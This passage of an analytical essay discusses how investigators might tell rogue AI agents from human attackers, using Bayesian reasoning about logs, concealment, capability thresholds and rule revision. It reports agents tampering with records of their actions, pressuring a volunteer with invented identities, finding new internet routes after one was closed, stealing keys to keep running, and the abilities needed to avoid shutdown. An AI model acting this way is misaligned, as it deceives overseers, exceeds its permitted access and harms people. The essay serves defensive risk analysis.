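Other clues may also become less useful. Murphy and Stone note that intelligence agencies have identified many attackers by their habits, such as how they design exploits or which malware they reuse. If agents write the code, these habits may disappear from attacks that people direct. An investigator who finds no sign of a human author will then learn very little about whether a human directed the attack.

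An agent that steals what it needs to keep running is another example. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys to commercial AI services and using them to pay for searches for more keys. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation", according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Amazon judged, with moderate confidence, that several groups linked to China were responsible. A year earlier, an investigator might have taken the same behaviour as a strong sign of a rogue AI.

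How fast such clues weaken depends partly on who has access to the best models. AISI found that the most capable open-weight model it had tested, which anyone can download and run, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. For earlier models, the gap was six to ten months. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

For a few months after a developer trains a much better model, the developer's agents may be using skills in tests that few criminals can match. An intrusion that shows those skills is fairly good evidence that the attacker was not an ordinary criminal, but that evidence weakens as open models catch up. It is never conclusive, because attackers can also misuse commercial models, as they did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported.

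We learn least about *R* from the measurements. In the Zero Energy test, AISI told the models what to attack, so the results show what they could do when instructed, not how often they would attack a system unasked. There is good evidence that a miss could now do more harm, that attackers are using agents more, and that some clues have become weaker, but much weaker evidence that rogue AI incidents have become a larger share of all incidents.

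### When agents hide their actions

Both METR and AISI found agents altering records of what they had done. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the July transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. If agents do this more often, an innocent-looking record becomes weaker evidence that an agent did nothing wrong.

Suppose that 95% of incidents with other causes look ordinary in the logs, compared with 10% of those caused by a rogue AI that doesn't hide its actions. With prior odds of 1 to 20, an ordinary-looking log lowers the probability of a rogue AI from about 5% to 0.5%. If rogue AIs hide their actions well enough that 80% of their incidents look ordinary, the same log lowers the probability only to about 4%, because a rogue AI would probably have left a similar log.

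A clean log is evidence of a rogue AI only if rogue AI incidents look ordinary more often than ordinary incidents do. With the figures above, even perfect concealment gives a likelihood ratio of just 1.05, which is almost no evidence. Treating a lack of traces as proof of a clever agent is a serious mistake, because an investigator could use the same reasoning to accuse an agent of anything.

Records that the agent couldn't have altered, such as those kept by the booking company's hosting provider, remain useful as evidence however capable the agent is. But a more capable agent may be able to alter records that its predecessor couldn't, so the company should recheck which records are secure whenever it installs a new model.

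Concealment also distorts what people learn from the attempts they catch. Suppose agents make 100 attempts to hide something, 80 of them clumsy and 20 skilful. If investigators catch half of the clumsy attempts and 5% of the skilful ones, they catch 41 attempts, 40 of them clumsy. They might conclude that agents are bad at hiding things. If a later model makes 20 clumsy attempts and 80 skilful ones, investigators with the same catch rates catch only 14. They could mistake this two-thirds drop for progress, even though the agents made as many attempts as before and hid more of them.

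Nobody knows how many attempts go unseen, and the ones people catch aren't necessarily the clumsiest. METR could examine the agents' written reasoning, which may have revealed some attempts that an ordinary log would not. But there was so much material that its researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Better AI could make investigators' tools more reliable, so evidence won't necessarily become weaker as AI improves. Whether investigators or rogue agents benefit more will probably depend on investigators having records that the agents can't tamper with.

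### Estimating risk as well as capability

Several AI developers already tie precautions to what their models can do. OpenAI, for example, considers a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

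In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues reviewed such rules and found that many rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to actual harm. They propose instead using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of factors that affect one another, with probabilities attached to the links. New evidence about one factor changes the estimates for the others. Their main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The factors include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to each victim, and how good the countermeasures are.

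Jackson and colleagues focus mainly on people who misuse AI, and they don't propose a single threshold. But a network could also represent rogue AI incidents, with separate factors for the number of agents, their access, their skill and their tendency to exceed their authority. If a developer cut off its agents' internet access, the estimate of *R* would fall even though the agents were just as capable. However, someone would have to supply a probability for every link, and there is little data on how often agents exceed their authority in everyday use, so the result could look much more precise than it is.

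Some researchers have also asked what an AI agent would need to become a threat actor in its own right rather than somebody's tool. Besides hacking, it would have to run its own servers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. Zero Energy tested only hacking. The other abilities greatly affect how much harm could follow from failing to identify a rogue AI. If an agent can only hack, the damage stops when its developer ends the run, but an agent that can also sustain itself could continue for months.

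The proposed precautions include tracking not only hacking but also these other abilities, sharing reports of unusual agent behaviour, and setting up decoys to attract agents. Companies that rent out computing power could also check who their customers are. Better checks could help identify who or what was behind an attack, although an agent using stolen accounts could get round them.

### Revising the rules after incidents or in advance

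Organisations can revise their rules after each incident, or decide in advance which measurements will prompt a revision. AISI took the first approach after its agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and, before resuming them, tightened control of internet access, added monitoring during tests, and reassessed how it designs them.

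The best argument for learning from incidents is that they reveal what capability tests miss. AISI could not have learned from a high score on a hacking test that an agent might invent several identities to pressure a volunteer. Incidents also show how agents behave when nobody has told them to attack anything, which is the largest gap in the evidence about *R*.

But one vivid event can have too much influence. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Suppose investigators who would recognise every case have found none in 1,000 investigations, and then find one. By the method used earlier, their average estimate of the share of incidents caused by rogue AI should rise from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. Managers who have spent a week reading about the incident might act as though the share were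 10%. A larger revision is reasonable only if the incident shows that conditions have changed or that investigators were missing earlier cases.

Rules based on incidents can also be too narrow. OpenAI closed one route to the internet in July, and its agents found another within days.

Waiting for incidents can also be too slow, especially when they take months to be disclosed. If an ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. If the odds of a rogue AI rose in proportion, which is only an assumption, the likelihood ratio needed for the private warning would fall from 50 to about 9 over that year. A company that had no incident of its own would have no reason to notice this change. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", and Haigh advises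 them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Rules tied in advance to measured capability avoid this delay. People can also agree on them before an incident frightens them or they come under pressure to release a product. OpenAI had defined its Critical level before it began to assess Astra. In August 2026, while testing was still under way, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. This is a sensible way to use a threshold, because a developer that waited for proof might keep testing a dangerous model under weak controls.

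The main problem is that capability measurements may soon be out of date. AISI and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts. A rule triggered by passing a certain test gives little warning if models go from failing every run to passing every run within one generation.

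The trend may also have become steeper. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A company that scheduled its reviews based on the old trend could fall behind.

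Measurements can also exaggerate what AI does outside tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the most influential benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real research tasks AI could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. If he is right, a rule tied to benchmarks may lead companies to act on evidence that is too weak. His criticism applies less to hacking, which often has a clear measure of success, but real networks are messier than simulated ones and may have people defending them.

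A rule that automatically requires less evidence with each new model also leaves out influences other than capability. These include the growth in human attacks, the weakening of familiar clues and the burden of extra false alarms, any of which could be a reason to require more evidence. It is better to use capability tests to estimate the harm from missing a rogue AI and what attackers will soon be able to do, while incidents are more useful for estimating how often agents exceed their authority and which clues they leave.

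A company can also separate its immediate response to an incident from any lasting change in its rules. When the booking company hears that another firm's agent has stolen a password, it should search its own logs for the same traces that day, because the search takes little effort. It can wait to change its prior until a scheduled review, when the cause may be clearer. A major new capability result should trigger an extra review. Giving every rule an expiry date, perhaps six months away, would keep the company from relying on old estimates just because nothing had happened.

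Few companies of that size could estimate all these numbers themselves. AISI already works with the NCSC, which publishes security advice for businesses, and the two could expand that advice to include estimates of how strong common clues still are as evidence. The investigators who handle the most incidents could supply the data by recording how often each clue appeared in cases that turned out to have an ordinary explanation.
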